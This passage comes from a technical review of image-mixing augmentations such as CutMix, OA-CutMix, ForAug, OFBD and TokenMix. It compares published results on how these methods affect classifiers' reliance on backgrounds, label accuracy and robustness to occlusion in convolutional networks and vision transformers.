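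Puzzle Mix and Co-Mixup also train on composites with split labels, but neither did worse than ordinary training, so split labels alone are unlikely to explain the result. The choice of content may matter more, since Puzzle Mix and Co-Mixup try to keep the important parts of each image, while CutMix often pastes in scenery. However, both methods also train the network on the unmixed images, which they have to process anyway to find the important regions. This extra training could account for some of their advantage.

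CutMix may also have had too little training to show its full benefit. Its clean error here was only one point below the ordinary network's, less than half the reduction that Yun and colleagues reached with 300 epochs. It is unclear whether longer training would reduce or increase the errors on replaced backgrounds.

### Self-supervised networks on the Background Challenge

In *Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation*, Mo, Kang and colleagues (2021) tested CutMix on the Background Challenge itself. The new backgrounds there contain no second object, which removes the main ambiguity in the Co-Mixup test. But their networks were self-supervised, meaning they learned from images without class labels.

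The two training methods, MoCo v2 and BYOL, both start by making two altered versions of a photograph, for example by cropping it in two places and changing the colours. The network turns each version into a list of numbers, and training makes the two lists similar.

MoCo v2 also makes the lists for different photographs dissimilar. It does this by maximising a contrastive score:

score = ln [ e^(s⁺/τ) ÷ (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ)) ]

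Here s⁺ is the similarity between two versions of the same photograph, each s⁻ is the similarity to a different photograph, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the score. The score is highest when s⁺ is large and every s⁻ is small. MoCo v2 uses a second copy of the network for one side of each comparison, and the weights of this copy slowly follow those of the first.

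BYOL also uses a slowly changing copy of the network, but it doesn't compare different photographs. Without that comparison, a network could get a perfect score by turning every image into the same list of numbers. BYOL helps prevent this by adding a small extra network to one side that predicts the other side's output.

Both methods can make a network confuse objects with their surroundings. If one crop shows a zebra and the other shows mainly savannah, the network learns to represent the two crops similarly, which makes zebra and savannah hard to tell apart.

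Mo and colleagues compared Mixup, CutMix and their own augmentation, background mixup. With each method, they trained an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet-9, then trained a simple classifier on the network's output using the class labels. For Mixup and CutMix, they also mixed the training target, so that a composite had to match both of its source photographs. The accuracies below are averages over three runs.

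| Training | Original | Only-BG-T | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 89.17% | 44.91% | 80.98% | 60.34% | 20.64 |
| MoCo v2 + Mixup | 88.51% | 44.41% | 80.85% | 60.68% | 20.17 |
| MoCo v2 + CutMix | 88.72% | 47.99% | 81.48% | 59.05% | 22.43 |
| MoCo v2 + background mixup | 90.73% | 41.95% | 84.13% | 66.89% | 17.24 |
| BYOL | 87.30% | 42.83% | 79.30% | 58.03% | 21.27 |
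| BYOL + Mixup | 85.70% | 41.00% | 78.61% | 56.27% | 22.34 |
| BYOL + CutMix | 86.52% | 45.88% | 79.74% | 56.46% | 23.28 |
| BYOL + background mixup | 89.30% | 39.94% | 81.28% | 63.83% | 17.45 |

CutMix widened the background gap by 1.8 points with MoCo v2 and by 2.0 with BYOL. It also raised accuracy on background-only images by about three points with both. Mixup had no consistent effect on the gap. The standard deviation of the gap over three runs was 0.36 points for plain MoCo v2 and 0.64 for plain BYOL, so the increases with CutMix are probably not due to chance, although the paper doesn't report standard deviations for the CutMix networks.

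The harm is small in absolute terms. Accuracy on Mixed-Rand fell by 1.3 points with MoCo v2 and 1.6 with BYOL, and the gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand also widened because accuracy on Mixed-Same rose slightly. In the Co-Mixup experiment, CutMix lowered accuracy by 4.6 points compared with ordinary training. This larger drop may be due to the visible parts of second objects in that test, to supervised training, or to the larger number of classes.

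On other unfamiliar images (sketches, stylised pictures, artistic renderings and images with noise or blur), networks trained with CutMix scored within about one point of networks trained without mixing. The wider background gap therefore doesn't seem to be part of a general loss of robustness.

### Background mixup

Background mixup changes only the object's surroundings. The method first trains an ordinary self-supervised network and uses it to map the regions that most distinguish each photograph from others. This map, called ContraCAM, is similar to a class activation map but doesn't need labels. It usually highlights the object.

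They then take a second photograph, find the largest rectangle that lies outside its highlighted region, and repeat it until it fills a whole image. The result is a picture of pure scenery. The new training image is

x = C ⊙ x₁ + (1 − C) ⊙ b₂

where x₁ is the first photograph, b₂ is the scenery from the second, and C is the map of the first photograph, with values between 0 and 1. Where C is close to 1 the object remains, and where it is close to 0 the new scenery replaces the old. Because the map is often inaccurate, a gradual blend worked better than cutting the object out at a fixed threshold.

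The model is still trained to match the new image to the photograph that supplied the object, and it is not rewarded for matching it to the one that supplied the background. Mo and colleagues applied the augmentation to only some images (with a probability of 0.4 for MoCo v2 and 0.3 for BYOL) because it can make training too difficult.

Background mixup narrowed the gap by 3.4 points for MoCo v2 and 3.8 for BYOL, and raised accuracy on the original images. Pasting objects onto new backgrounds with accurate object masks instead of estimated maps reduced reliance on backgrounds further, narrowing the gap to 12.5 points for MoCo v2 and 14.4 for BYOL.

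*Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) independently supports this. Changing the backgrounds of training images reduced the gap for the self-supervised methods it tested, and swapping in other backgrounds generally worked at least as well as removing them.

The gap can understate an improvement because it is a difference in points. *OAMixer* (2022) tested a small DeiT trained on ImageNet-9, before and after adding a layer that uses information about which patches belong to an object. The best version of the layer raised accuracy on Mixed-Rand from 39.6% to 51.5%, but the gap fell only from 23.8 to 21.9 points because accuracy on Mixed-Same rose too. The ratio of Mixed-Rand accuracy to Mixed-Same accuracy shows a larger improvement, from 62% to 70%. Both measures worsened with CutMix, where the ratio fell from 74.5%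 to 72.5% for MoCo v2 and from 73.2% to 70.8% for BYOL.

### Why CutMix might increase reliance on backgrounds

Neither study tested why CutMix did worse, so the following explanations are hypotheses.

One possibility is that labels based on area reward a network for reading a class from scenery. When a pasted rectangle from a photograph of a cow shows only pasture, the network can match the label only by learning that pasture means "cow". (How often labels go wrong in this way, and how to correct them, is a question for methods that use the object's outline.)

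The higher accuracy on background-only images fits this account, though the account applies a little differently to the self-supervised networks, which learn without class labels. They are trained to match each CutMix composite to both of its source photographs, and a piece of savannah is good evidence of which photograph it came from. This training may therefore favour learning backgrounds even more than supervised training does. If so, the results for MoCo v2 and BYOL would overstate the effect on ordinary classifiers.

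It is also possible that CutMix doesn't separate objects from their surroundings. A rectangle large enough to contain a fish usually contains some of the water around it too. When CutMix pastes that rectangle into a photograph of a street, the fish still has water next to it. This breaks the link between the fish and the distant parts of its original scene, but not the link between the fish and the water touching it. Mixed-Rand training and background mixup, by contrast, both change what lies directly beside the object.

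These two accounts could both be true, but they lead to different predictions. If the labels are the problem, keeping the rectangles and counting only the object's pixels toward the label should help. If the rectangles are the problem, correcting the labels will help less, and the cut has to follow the object's outline.

The CutMix network may also have done well with noise but badly with another photograph because it spreads evidence over the whole picture. This helps a network when some evidence is missing, but hurts it when some supports the wrong class. Suppose that one network gets 4 points of evidence for "cow" from the animal's body and 1 from the pasture, while another gets 3 from each. Both recognise the cow when noise replaces the pasture, because nothing supports another class. If the new background instead supports "car" as strongly as the pasture supported "cow", the first network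 still scores "cow" higher, by 4 to 1, but the second has a tie at 3 to 3.

Oh and Yun's proof gives this idea some theoretical support, since in their model scenery that predicts a class would contribute as much as a part of the object. But the proof doesn't explicitly include such scenery, and the numbers of points above are invented, so the idea remains an interpretation of the two experiments.

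### Several shortcuts at once

The background is one of several shortcuts, which are cues that can predict an object's class without being part of the object. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that when training data contain more than one shortcut, reducing a model's reliance on one can increase its reliance on another. They showed this on ImageNet and on UrbanCars, a dataset they created.

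UrbanCars lets researchers measure the cues separately. According to the paper's supplement, every image is labeled with the type of car, the background and another object beside the car. The training set has 4,000 images for each of the two types of car, but each type appears more often with some backgrounds and objects than with others, so a model can learn to use either cue in place of the car. Researchers can then change one cue at a time in the test images to see which one a training method has made the model rely on more.

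This distinction matters for the Co-Mixup result because its replaced backgrounds contain both scenery and parts of other objects. A method could make a network less sensitive to one and more sensitive to the other, and a single error rate would not show this trade-off.

How shortcuts interact is still uncertain. *MiMu* (2025) suggests that a model may rely less on a strong shortcut when the data also contain a weak one, but says the effects of such combinations are unknown. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that researchers have lacked a theory of when reducing one shortcut strengthens another. It considers edits that change a suspected shortcut but not the label, such as replacing a background, and says that any set of edits covers only some of the shortcuts in real data. Background mixup could therefore still leave a network dependent on an object that often appears next to the one it should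 recognise.

### CutMix in segmentation

*The Impact of CutMix on Reliability and Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (Landgraf and Ulrich, 2026) found that CutMix had little effect on segmentation accuracy, but it tested images with artificial fog rather than swapped backgrounds. The study trained three convolutional networks and three transformers to assign a class to every pixel of a street scene, then tested them on the same kind of scene with fog added. In the densest fog, CutMix changed the overlap between predicted and true regions, the usual accuracy measure, by between −2.0 and +3.2 points, with no consistent direction. It generally improved the networks' uncertainty estimates, so wrong pixels were more often marked as uncertain. Fog makes objects harder to see but leaves cars on roads and people on pavements, so a network that relies on these settings can still use them. Segmentation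 also labels the background separately from the objects, so a network is less likely to learn to treat a piece of road as evidence that the whole picture shows a car.

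## Mixing guided by the outline of the object

CutMix weights labels by area, so a class can get weight even when its object isn't visible. If a patch from a dog photograph covers a quarter of a cat photograph but shows only grass, "dog" still gets a weight of 0.25.

If the trainer knows where the object is, they can fix a mismatch between the mixed image and its label by either correcting the label or moving the cut so that the image shows the labeled object.

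### How far the labels miss the objects

Nauen and colleagues measured the problem in their paper on OA-CutMix (object-aware CutMix), using SAM3, a program that outlines whatever a text prompt describes, to find the labelled object in each training image. They compared the area rule of Yun and colleagues with each image's share of the object pixels that remain visible after mixing. The two differed by 21.5 percentage points on average, and their correlation was only 0.587.

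In 13.3% of the mixed ImageNet pictures, the pasted rectangle contained no part of the object from its source image, yet that object's class received an average weight of 15.3%. In another 3.7%, the rectangle completely covered the object in the other image, and that object's class received an average weight of 45.4%. Nauen and colleagues call these weights ghost labels. They are most common with small objects, and occur in a third of the pictures for the smallest fifth of objects.

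Ghost labels account for only about 3.7 of the 21.5 points of average discrepancy, calculated by multiplying the frequencies by the weights. The rest comes from pictures in which both objects are at least partly visible, but not in proportion to the areas. Because objects tend to be near the middle, a small box often misses them, while a large box leaves only a border containing little of the object. CutMix therefore tends to give too much label weight to the object inside a small box and the object outside a large one.

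Visible area is also an imperfect standard, because it gives equal weight to a dog's head and an equally large piece of its back, even though the head identifies the animal better. The 21.5 points are the difference between two rules, neither of which is known to give the correct label.

### OA-CutMix: the same pictures with new labels

OA-CutMix pastes rectangles exactly as CutMix does and changes only the weight of the first image's class:

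λ = fA ÷ (fA + fB)

In absolute mode, fA and fB are the numbers of object pixels still visible from each image. Relative mode divides each number by the object's full size, so a fully visible small dog counts as much as a fully visible large one.

Suppose the cat in the example covers 15,000 pixels and the pasted rectangle hides 3,000 of them. Then fA is 12,000 in absolute mode and 0.8 in relative mode. If the rectangle shows only grass, fB is 0 and "dog" gets no weight. The second row below gives the case where the rectangle contains 6,000 of the dog's 8,000 pixels.

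| Content of the pasted quarter | Weight of "dog", CutMix | Absolute mode | Relative mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only grass | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Three quarters of the dog | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

Nauen and colleagues compared OA-CutMix with more than ten other mixing methods, using two sizes each of ResNet and DeiT. They trained the networks from scratch on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet-200 (200 ImageNet classes at full resolution), and fine-tuned pretrained ones on pictures of aircraft, cars and birds. The table shows clean accuracy for the larger networks trained from scratch, with OA-CutMix in relative mode.

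| Dataset and network | No mixing | CutMix | Puzzle Mix | OA-CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, DeiT-S | 66.91% | 79.14% | 77.27% | 80.42% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 78.09% | 79.34% | 81.20% | 81.41% |
| TinyImageNet, DeiT-S | 46.18% | 58.86% | 60.81% | 64.94% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-50 | 57.37% | 61.79% | 65.37% | 64.48% |
| ImageNet-200, DeiT-S | 74.56% | 83.43% | 82.75% | 84.18% |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-50 | 86.81% | 87.74% | 87.91% | 88.19% |

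OA-CutMix beat CutMix by an average of 1.9 points with DeiT and 1.0 with ResNet. It was the best method in all six DeiT settings but only one of the six ResNet settings, although its ResNet average of 76.28% was just above Puzzle Mix's 76.23%. The paper doesn't report how much results varied across repeated runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The largest gain, on TinyImageNet, may partly reflect a poor CutMix run, because the larger DeiT scored lower with CutMix than the smaller one (58.86% against 61.08%).

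The fine-tuning results for ResNet-50 are harder to trust. On the birds, it scored 9.44% without mixing, 49.62% with CutMix and 82.71% with OA-CutMix in absolute mode, while plain Mixup reached 83.00%. Corrected labels are unlikely to explain a gain of 33 points when Mixup, which uses no object masks, does just as well. The gain for DeiT-S on the birds is more believable, from 79.69% with CutMix to 82.00% in relative mode, but Puzzle Mix reached 84.05%.

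If better labels cause the improvement, it should be largest for small objects, where CutMix's labels are least accurate. Nauen and colleagues found this pattern for DeiT-S on TinyImageNet and for ResNet-50 on the aircraft. The ResNet-50 result is weak support because it comes from another fine-tuning comparison in which CutMix performed unusually poorly (72.07%, compared with 86.02% without mixing).

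The researchers also tested deliberately wrong masks by shuffling them across classes, so that an image usually had the mask of an unrelated object. In relative mode, DeiT-S still reached 62.50% on TinyImageNet, a gain of 3.6 points compared with 6.1 with the right masks. ResNet-50 gained 1.6 points instead of 2.7. In absolute mode, the wrong masks preserved a smaller share of the gain. Wrong masks may still help because most objects are near the middle, so even another image's mask gives less weight to a patch from the edge. Much of the benefit may therefore come from knowing roughly where objects usually are, and the rest from the actual outline.

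In absolute mode, OA-CutMix also reduced the average gap between the networks' confidence and their accuracy, from 8.75 to 3.27 points for DeiT and from 9.08 to 4.27 for ResNet.

Nauen and colleagues tested neither occlusion nor reliance on backgrounds. Removing the label weight for grass is a good reason to expect models to rely less on backgrounds. Higher accuracy on ordinary test images doesn't show that they do, because dogs in those images still stand on grass.

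### ForAug: the whole object on another background

The same five researchers had earlier taken the other approach in *ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025), which cuts out the object, fills the hole it left, and places the object on a different background. The new image takes its label entirely from the object. Background mixup, from the previous section, is similar but uses a blurry map instead of an outline.

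The first stage, segmentation, uses Grounded SAM, another program that outlines objects from a text prompt. The prompt names the class and its broader category, for example "a sorrel, a type of horse". More general prompts produce further candidate masks. For each candidate, an inpainting program removes the object and fills the gap with plausible scenery.

Filtering then picks the best candidate for each image. Six pretrained classifiers look at the cut-out object and the filled background separately, and the candidate with the highest score wins:

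score = ln pobj + ln(1 − pbg) + 2 ln(1 − |r − 0.1|)

Here pobj is the average probability that the classifiers assign to the correct class when given only the object, pbg is the same average for the background, and r is the object's size relative to the background. A good candidate has a recognisable object that isn't much larger than necessary and a background that no longer reveals the class.

For instance, a mask that includes a whole dog might give pobj = 0.8, pbg = 0.1 and r = 0.3, for a score of −0.77. A smaller mask that leaves the dog's head in the background might give 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, for a score of −1.20. The filter keeps the first, although the second has the preferred size. It also discards the roughly one in ten backgrounds that are more than 80% filled in.

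The method recombines objects and backgrounds during training, and each object appears once per pass through the data, at a random position and a varying size. Drawing the background from any class gave the best results on ImageNet. Some training images remain unaltered, and their share grows as training proceeds. On TinyImageNet, including these images added three to four points over training on recombined images alone.

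On ImageNet, ForAug raised the accuracy of a small vision transformer (ViT-S) from 79.1% to 81.4%. The benefit depends on the training recipe as well as the architecture. ForAug did not improve the small and medium versions of DeiT, which use a heavier augmentation recipe, but it raised the large version's accuracy by 3.1 points. On TinyImageNet, it raised ViT-S from 68.3% to 77.5% and ResNet-50 from 77.8% to 81.0%.

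ForAug can replace CutMix or be combined with it. On ten ImageNet classes, replacing CutMix with ForAug raised accuracy from 90.2% to 91.7% for ResNet-50 and from 78.9% to 80.9% for ViT-S. Nauen and colleagues also combined ForAug with Mixup and CutMix on all of ImageNet.

### Backgrounds, positions and sizes after ForAug

Unlike the OA-CutMix paper, the ForAug paper tests the effect of backgrounds. It compares accuracy on usual and unusual backgrounds in three datasets: its own recombined images, the Background Challenge, and CounterAnimal, which contains animals in common and uncommon surroundings. The paper reports that ForAug narrowed the gap for all the models tested, mostly by improving accuracy on the unusual backgrounds. It shows these results only in a chart.

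A fourth dataset, Corner-Cases, contains objects cut out of ImageNet validation images by their bounding boxes and pasted onto filled-in backgrounds. The accuracies below are for 84-pixel objects in the centre of a 224×224 image. The fourth column is accuracy on random backgrounds divided by accuracy on original ones. Each cell gives the result without ForAug, then with it.

| Network | Original background | Random background | Ratio | Centre bias |
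|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 56.8% → 66.3% | 31.3% → 47.7% | 55% → 72% | 22.8% → 19.9% |
| DeiT-S | 62.8% → 62.1% | 37.1% → 41.6% | 59% → 67% | 18.9% → 19.5% |
| DeiT-L | 55.7% → 66.6% | 30.3% → 45.3% | 54% → 68% | 19.2% → 16.0% |
| Swin-Ti | 60.0% → 66.4% | 39.6% → 47.8% | 66% → 72% | 21.6% → 14.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 65.8% → 68.5% | 44.4% → 48.5% | 67% → 71% | 24.0% → 16.4% |

All five networks became less sensitive to the change of background, though each still lost more than a quarter of its accuracy. DeiT-S is the most informative case because its improvement can't come from better classification in general. It did slightly worse on original backgrounds but 4.5 points better on random ones.

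Corner-Cases resembles ForAug's training images, since both place a resized object on a filled-in background. Some of the gain may therefore come from familiarity with such images, a problem that also affected the occlusion tests. CounterAnimal is less open to this objection because it doesn't depend on cutting and pasting.

Centre bias measures how much a network depends on the object being in the middle of the picture. The researchers divided the picture into a 3×3 grid, placed the object in each cell in turn, and compared average accuracy in the eight outer cells with accuracy in the centre. A bias of 20% means that accuracy outside the centre was a fifth lower. ForAug reduced the bias for every network tested except DeiT-S. The bias fell most, by more than seven points, for ResNet-50, the large ViT and both sizes of Swin.

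ForAug also helped with small objects. On Corner-Cases with original backgrounds, ViT-S's accuracy on centred 56-pixel objects was 57% of its accuracy on centred 112-pixel objects, and ForAug raised this ratio to 65%. None of these tests hides part of the object, so they give no evidence about occlusion.

### OFBD: classes with few examples

Reliance on backgrounds may be especially harmful for classes with few training images. If a dataset has only ten photographs of Arctic foxes, all ten may show snow. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) address this in *OFBD* (object-focused background debiasing) with a modified CutMix that keeps a region around the object and replaces everything else with another photograph.

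OFBD draws random rectangles on an image instead of tracing the object's outline, and a small network, the selector, chooses several to keep. The selector learns by reinforcement learning, trying different choices and earning a reward when the classifier gives a higher probability to the class of the image the rectangles came from than to the class of the image that supplied the new surroundings. This reward doesn't guarantee that the selector focuses on the object. If the classifier already associates snow with Arctic foxes, for example, the selector could earn rewards for keeping snow.

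A second component, inside the classifier, estimates how much each position in the network's last feature grid resembles background and reduces that position's influence on the answer. The published scores imply average weights of about 0.68 for background positions and 0.82 for object positions, so the correction is mild.

Chen and colleagues added OFBD to an existing method for unbalanced data, BCL, and tested both versions on a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few images:

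| Test image | BCL | BCL + OFBD |
|---|---|---|
| Object only | 40.18% | 41.99% |
| Background only (lower is better) | 20.15% | 18.91% |
| Object on a swapped background | 31.21% | 38.23% |

The swapped-background result improved by 7.0 points, but the object-only result improved by only 1.8. With BCL alone, the result was 9.0 points lower on a foreign background than with no background at all, and with OFBD it was 3.8 points lower. The network became only slightly better at recognising isolated objects but was much less affected by misleading backgrounds. In the Co-Mixup experiment, by contrast, CutMix made misleading backgrounds more harmful.

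These background tests compare plain BCL with the complete OFBD, so they don't show how much the modified CutMix contributed, or whether ordinary CutMix would have helped or hurt. Chen and colleagues do compare the two forms of CutMix by the share of the gradient (the signal that adjusts the weights) that comes from background regions during training. In classes with few images, this share rose more with ordinary CutMix. That suggests the choice of region matters, but the share doesn't measure errors on swapped backgrounds.

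On an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, where the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest, OFBD raised BCL's overall accuracy from 51.84% to 54.19%. Most of the gain came from classes with fewer than 20 training images, where accuracy rose from 33.07% to 40.34%.

### Separating the cut from the label

The previous section left open whether CutMix increases reliance on backgrounds because of its labels or because its rectangles include background as well as the object. An experiment to decide between these explanations has to vary the labels and the shape of the pasted region separately, then test on images with swapped backgrounds. The comparisons below fall short of this in different ways.

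| Comparison | Where the cut falls | How the label is set | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix and OA-CutMix | Same | Changes | Clean accuracy |
| Three label rules for pasted objects (ForAug) | Same | Changes | Clean accuracy |
| Four ways to choose the kept region (OFBD) | Changes | Possibly changes | Clean accuracy |
| CutMix and ForAug | Changes | Changes | Clean accuracy |
| BCL with and without OFBD | Changes | Changes | Swapped backgrounds |

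OA-CutMix comes closest to isolating the effect of the label. The paper suggests that methods such as Puzzle Mix may succeed mainly because they choose patches that fit the label better. The similar average accuracy of OA-CutMix and Puzzle Mix with ResNet is consistent with this, but two methods can reach the same accuracy for different reasons. Other methods correct the label without an outline. *TdAttenMix* (2025), for example, bases half of the label's weight on area and half on attention.

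An experiment in the ForAug paper offers less support for label correction. The researchers pasted cut-out objects onto ordinary ImageNet photographs, which still contained their own objects, and trained ViT-S on the composites. Accuracy was 31.3% when the label named the background photograph's class, 32.0% when it was split between both classes, and 31.6% when it named the pasted object's class. The differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

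Further changes to the images had a much larger effect. Varying the size of the objects raised accuracy to 43.0%, removing the second object from the background raised it to 68.7%, and adding unaltered images raised it to 81.2%. The label rule stayed the same throughout, but removing the second object also made the label correct. Networks with an accuracy of around 31% are also a poor guide to ordinary CutMix training, which produces far more accurate networks.

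OFBD compares ways of choosing the region to cut, but the comparison may not isolate the effect of that choice. With BCL on the unbalanced CIFAR-100, accuracy was 52.17% with random regions, 52.43% with regions from an outlining program, 52.63% with regions from class activation maps, and 54.19% with the trained selector. The first three are too close to separate with 10,000 test images. The last figure matches the complete OFBD, while another table in the paper gives 53.38% for the modified CutMix without the second component. If the other three figures also exclude that component, the selector's advantage over random regions is about 1.2 points, not 2.0. The paper also reports correcting the mixed labels but does not state the rule, so the labels may have changed along with the regions.

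A simple experiment would train one network with CutMix and another with OA-CutMix, using the same rectangles, and test both on the Background Challenge. A narrower background gap with OA-CutMix would suggest that CutMix's labels widen the gap.

### Masks, computing time and segmentation errors

OA-CutMix needs a mask for every training image, but each mask is computed only once. For the 100,000 images of TinyImageNet, this took 152 minutes on one H100 graphics processor, less time than one training run. (The paper gives the speed as 657 images per second, but the total time implies 657 per minute.) At the slower speed, all of ImageNet would take about 32 hours. Mixing a batch then takes about 1 millisecond, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for CutMix and roughly 300 for Puzzle Mix.

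ForAug takes more computation because it also has to fill the holes. On 16 H100 processors, preparing ImageNet takes almost nine days with the better inpainting program and about 16 hours with a faster one. The results need 73 GB of storage, but recombination slows training by only about 1%. OFBD avoids this preparation, but by default it makes six mixed versions of an image and runs the classifier on each.

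Automatic programs produce good but imperfect masks. SAM3 found no object in 1.6% of ImageNet images. On average, 91% of a Grounded SAM mask lay inside the true bounding box. The program found 98% of the objects in images with one object, but only 67% in images with four. In fewer than a tenth of the training images, the mask covered almost the whole picture.

Nauen and colleagues also tested ForAug with shrunken and enlarged masks. Accuracy fell quickly when the masks cut into the object but stayed stable when they included some of its surroundings. For clean accuracy, a mask that is too large is therefore safer than one that is too small. This may not hold when backgrounds are swapped, because the cut-out object then includes some of its old background.

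## Vision transformers with missing patches

Most of the results so far come from convolutional networks. A vision transformer processes an image as a grid of patches, so a simple way to test it under occlusion is to blank out some of them. Transformers do well on this test, but the best-known ones were also trained on CutMix images, so their robustness may not come from the architecture alone.

### Patch drop

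In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) divided each ImageNet validation image into a 14×14 grid and blacked out some of the squares. In the random version of this patch-drop test, they chose the squares at random and reported the average accuracy over five draws.

Two other versions estimate where the object is from the attention map of DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels. One removes the patches with the most attention first, and the other starts with those that have the least. The percentages in these versions are shares of the total attention, not of the area, and half of the attention may fall on a tenth of the picture.

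DeiT-S, the small version of DeiT, classified 70% of the images correctly when a random half of the squares were black. ResNet-50, which is about the same size, scored 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. The larger DeiT-B scored 37% even with 90% of the squares black. Transformers also did better than ResNet-50 in both attention-guided versions.

Naseer and colleagues then compared each network's final features for the original image with those for the blanked version. With half of the squares missing, the correlation was 0.77 for DeiT-B and 0.13 for ResNet-50. The early layers of DeiT-B attended to the whole image, while the later layers concentrated on the squares that were still visible. They concluded that transformers are robust because attention can adapt to the content of each image.

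Missing information alone can't explain why ResNet-50 did so badly. In the 2019 tests, an ordinary ResNet-50 was 54% accurate when a black square covered the central quarter of the picture. Patch drop at 50% hides twice the area, but it also creates many more artificial edges. In a random pattern, about 183 of the 364 borders between neighbouring squares separate a black square from a visible one, making roughly 2,900 pixels of edge. A single black square of the same area has about 630.

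DeiT avoids most of the edges created by blacking out patches because the test uses the same grid as the network. Each 16×16 patch is either intact or completely black, so none of these edges fall inside a patch. A ResNet's kernels cross them throughout the image. The test therefore favours DeiT, and the size of its lead may not carry over to occluders that cut through patches.

### What mixing contributes

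The DeiT recipe of Touvron and colleagues uses Mixup, CutMix, random erasing and repeated augmentation, which puts several altered copies of an image in the same batch. They found that transformers need strong augmentation and that almost every method they tried was useful.

Naseer and colleagues' own results suggest that such recipes matter for robustness. On images with noise, blur and similar distortions, every model they list as trained with augmentation, including DeiT, had a lower error than every model they list as trained without it, including ResNet-50.

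Isolating the effect of mixing requires training the same transformer with and without it. In *MergeMix*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) trained DeiT-S on ImageNet for 300 epochs, both without mixing and with several mixing methods, and then hid between 0% and 90% of each test image. All the networks used the same optimiser and a batch size of 1,024. They were all trained with flips, crops and RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen changes to single images, so even the network without mixing had fairly strong augmentation.

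The last two columns below are ratios calculated from the published accuracies. The paper labels the fourth row "DeiT", which presumably means alternating between Mixup and CutMix, as in the DeiT recipe.

| Training | Clean accuracy | 50% hidden | 90% hidden | Retained at 50% | Retained at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 75.46% | 67.94% | 34.08% | 90.0% | 45.2% |
| Mixup | 78.74% | 71.85% | 33.08% | 91.2% | 42.0% |
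| CutMix | 80.16% | 72.92% | 39.69% | 91.0% | 49.5% |
| Mixup and CutMix | 80.27% | 72.25% | 38.81% | 90.0% | 48.3% |

Trained without Mixup or CutMix, DeiT-S scored 67.94% with half of the picture hidden, close to the 70% that Naseer and colleagues reported for the standard version. The two augmentations therefore can't explain most of its lead over ResNet-50. Other possible causes are the rest of the training recipe, the architecture, and the alignment of the hidden squares with the model's patches.

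On unaltered images, the CutMix network was 4.7 points more accurate than the network trained without mixing, and its lead grew to 5.0 points with half of the picture hidden. The network trained without mixing kept 90.0% of its clean accuracy when half of the picture was hidden. If the CutMix network had kept the same share, it would have led by 4.2 points, so only about 0.7 points of its lead reflect lower sensitivity to the missing squares.

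With 90% of the image hidden, the CutMix network led the one trained without mixing by 5.6 points. Better classification in general accounts for 2.1 of these, and the other 3.5 suggest that CutMix helps when very little of the image remains. This extra robustness was still small with 80% hidden, where the CutMix network retained 69.8% of its accuracy, compared with 68.4% without mixing. Mixup raised accuracy with 50% hidden but lowered it slightly with 90% hidden.

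The paper gives one figure for each setting and doesn't report how much results vary between training runs. Its description of the test also doesn't specify the size of the hidden squares or what fills them. Elsewhere in the paper, the Mixup network's clean accuracy is 77.80%, almost a point lower than in the occlusion results. A one-point difference in retained accuracy therefore means little, but the four-point difference at 90% is more likely to be real.

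These gains are much smaller than the 18.5-point rise in retained accuracy that CutMix gave ResNet-50 in 2019. The tests differ, but the gains are smaller partly because DeiT-S had much less accuracy to recover. Without mixing, it retained 94.6% of its accuracy with 30% of the picture hidden.

CutMix helped transformers more on CIFAR-100, whose images Jin and colleagues enlarged to 224×224 pixels. With half of each image hidden, the smallest DeiT retained 77.1% of its accuracy when trained without mixing and 88.3% when trained with CutMix. A small version of the original vision transformer retained 80.9% and 89.7%, respectively. CIFAR-100 has only 50,000 training images, so the benefit may depend on how much other data a transformer has to learn from.

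### TokenMix: scattered blocks instead of one rectangle

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) redesigned CutMix for transformers in *TokenMix*. They argue that pasting a single rectangle suits convolutional networks better, because it discourages them from relying on one small neighbourhood, whereas a transformer can already relate distant patches in its first layer. TokenMix therefore replaces several separate blocks of at least 14 patches each with content from a second image, until that content fills a set share of the picture, usually half.

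TokenMix also changes the labels. A pretrained network produces an activation map for each original image, scaled so that its values add up to 1. The weight of a class is the sum of its image's map over the patches used in the mixture. Suppose the visible half of a cow picture contains 90% of the cow's map, and the pasted half of a car picture contains 30% of the car's. By the published formula, the weights are 0.9 for "cow" and 0.3 for "car". The weights don't have to add up to 1, and the loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

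Liu and colleagues tested the cut and the label separately, which the comparisons in the previous section didn't fully do. The figures are clean accuracy on ImageNet:

| Cut | Label | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rectangle | By area | 79.8% | 79.3% |
| Scattered blocks | By area | 80.6% | 79.7% |
| Scattered single patches | By area | 80.6% | 78.3% |
| One rectangle | By activation map | 80.5% | 79.8% |

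Each change alone improved DeiT-S by about the same amount, and the two together raised its score to 80.8%. Scattering single patches improved DeiT-S but lowered ResNet-50's score by a point, which is consistent with convolutional networks performing poorly with large numbers of artificial edges.

Liu and colleagues also examined what the class token of DeiT-S attends to. With CutMix, it attended to background areas in layers 5 to 10, while with TokenMix it attended more to the object. They attribute this to CutMix's inaccurate labels. The finding fits the evidence from ResNets that CutMix increases reliance on backgrounds, but it is based on example images. The comparison is also with TokenMix, not with training without mixing, so it doesn't show that CutMix made attention worse. Attention to the background in a middle layer also may not affect the final answer.

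TokenMix's lead over CutMix in patch-drop tests grew with the share of the image removed, reaching about 10 points at 80%. The lead was one point on clean images, so most of the 10-point gap reflects lower sensitivity to missing patches. The paper plots these results as curves and gives no table of values.

### TransMix: labels from the network's own attention

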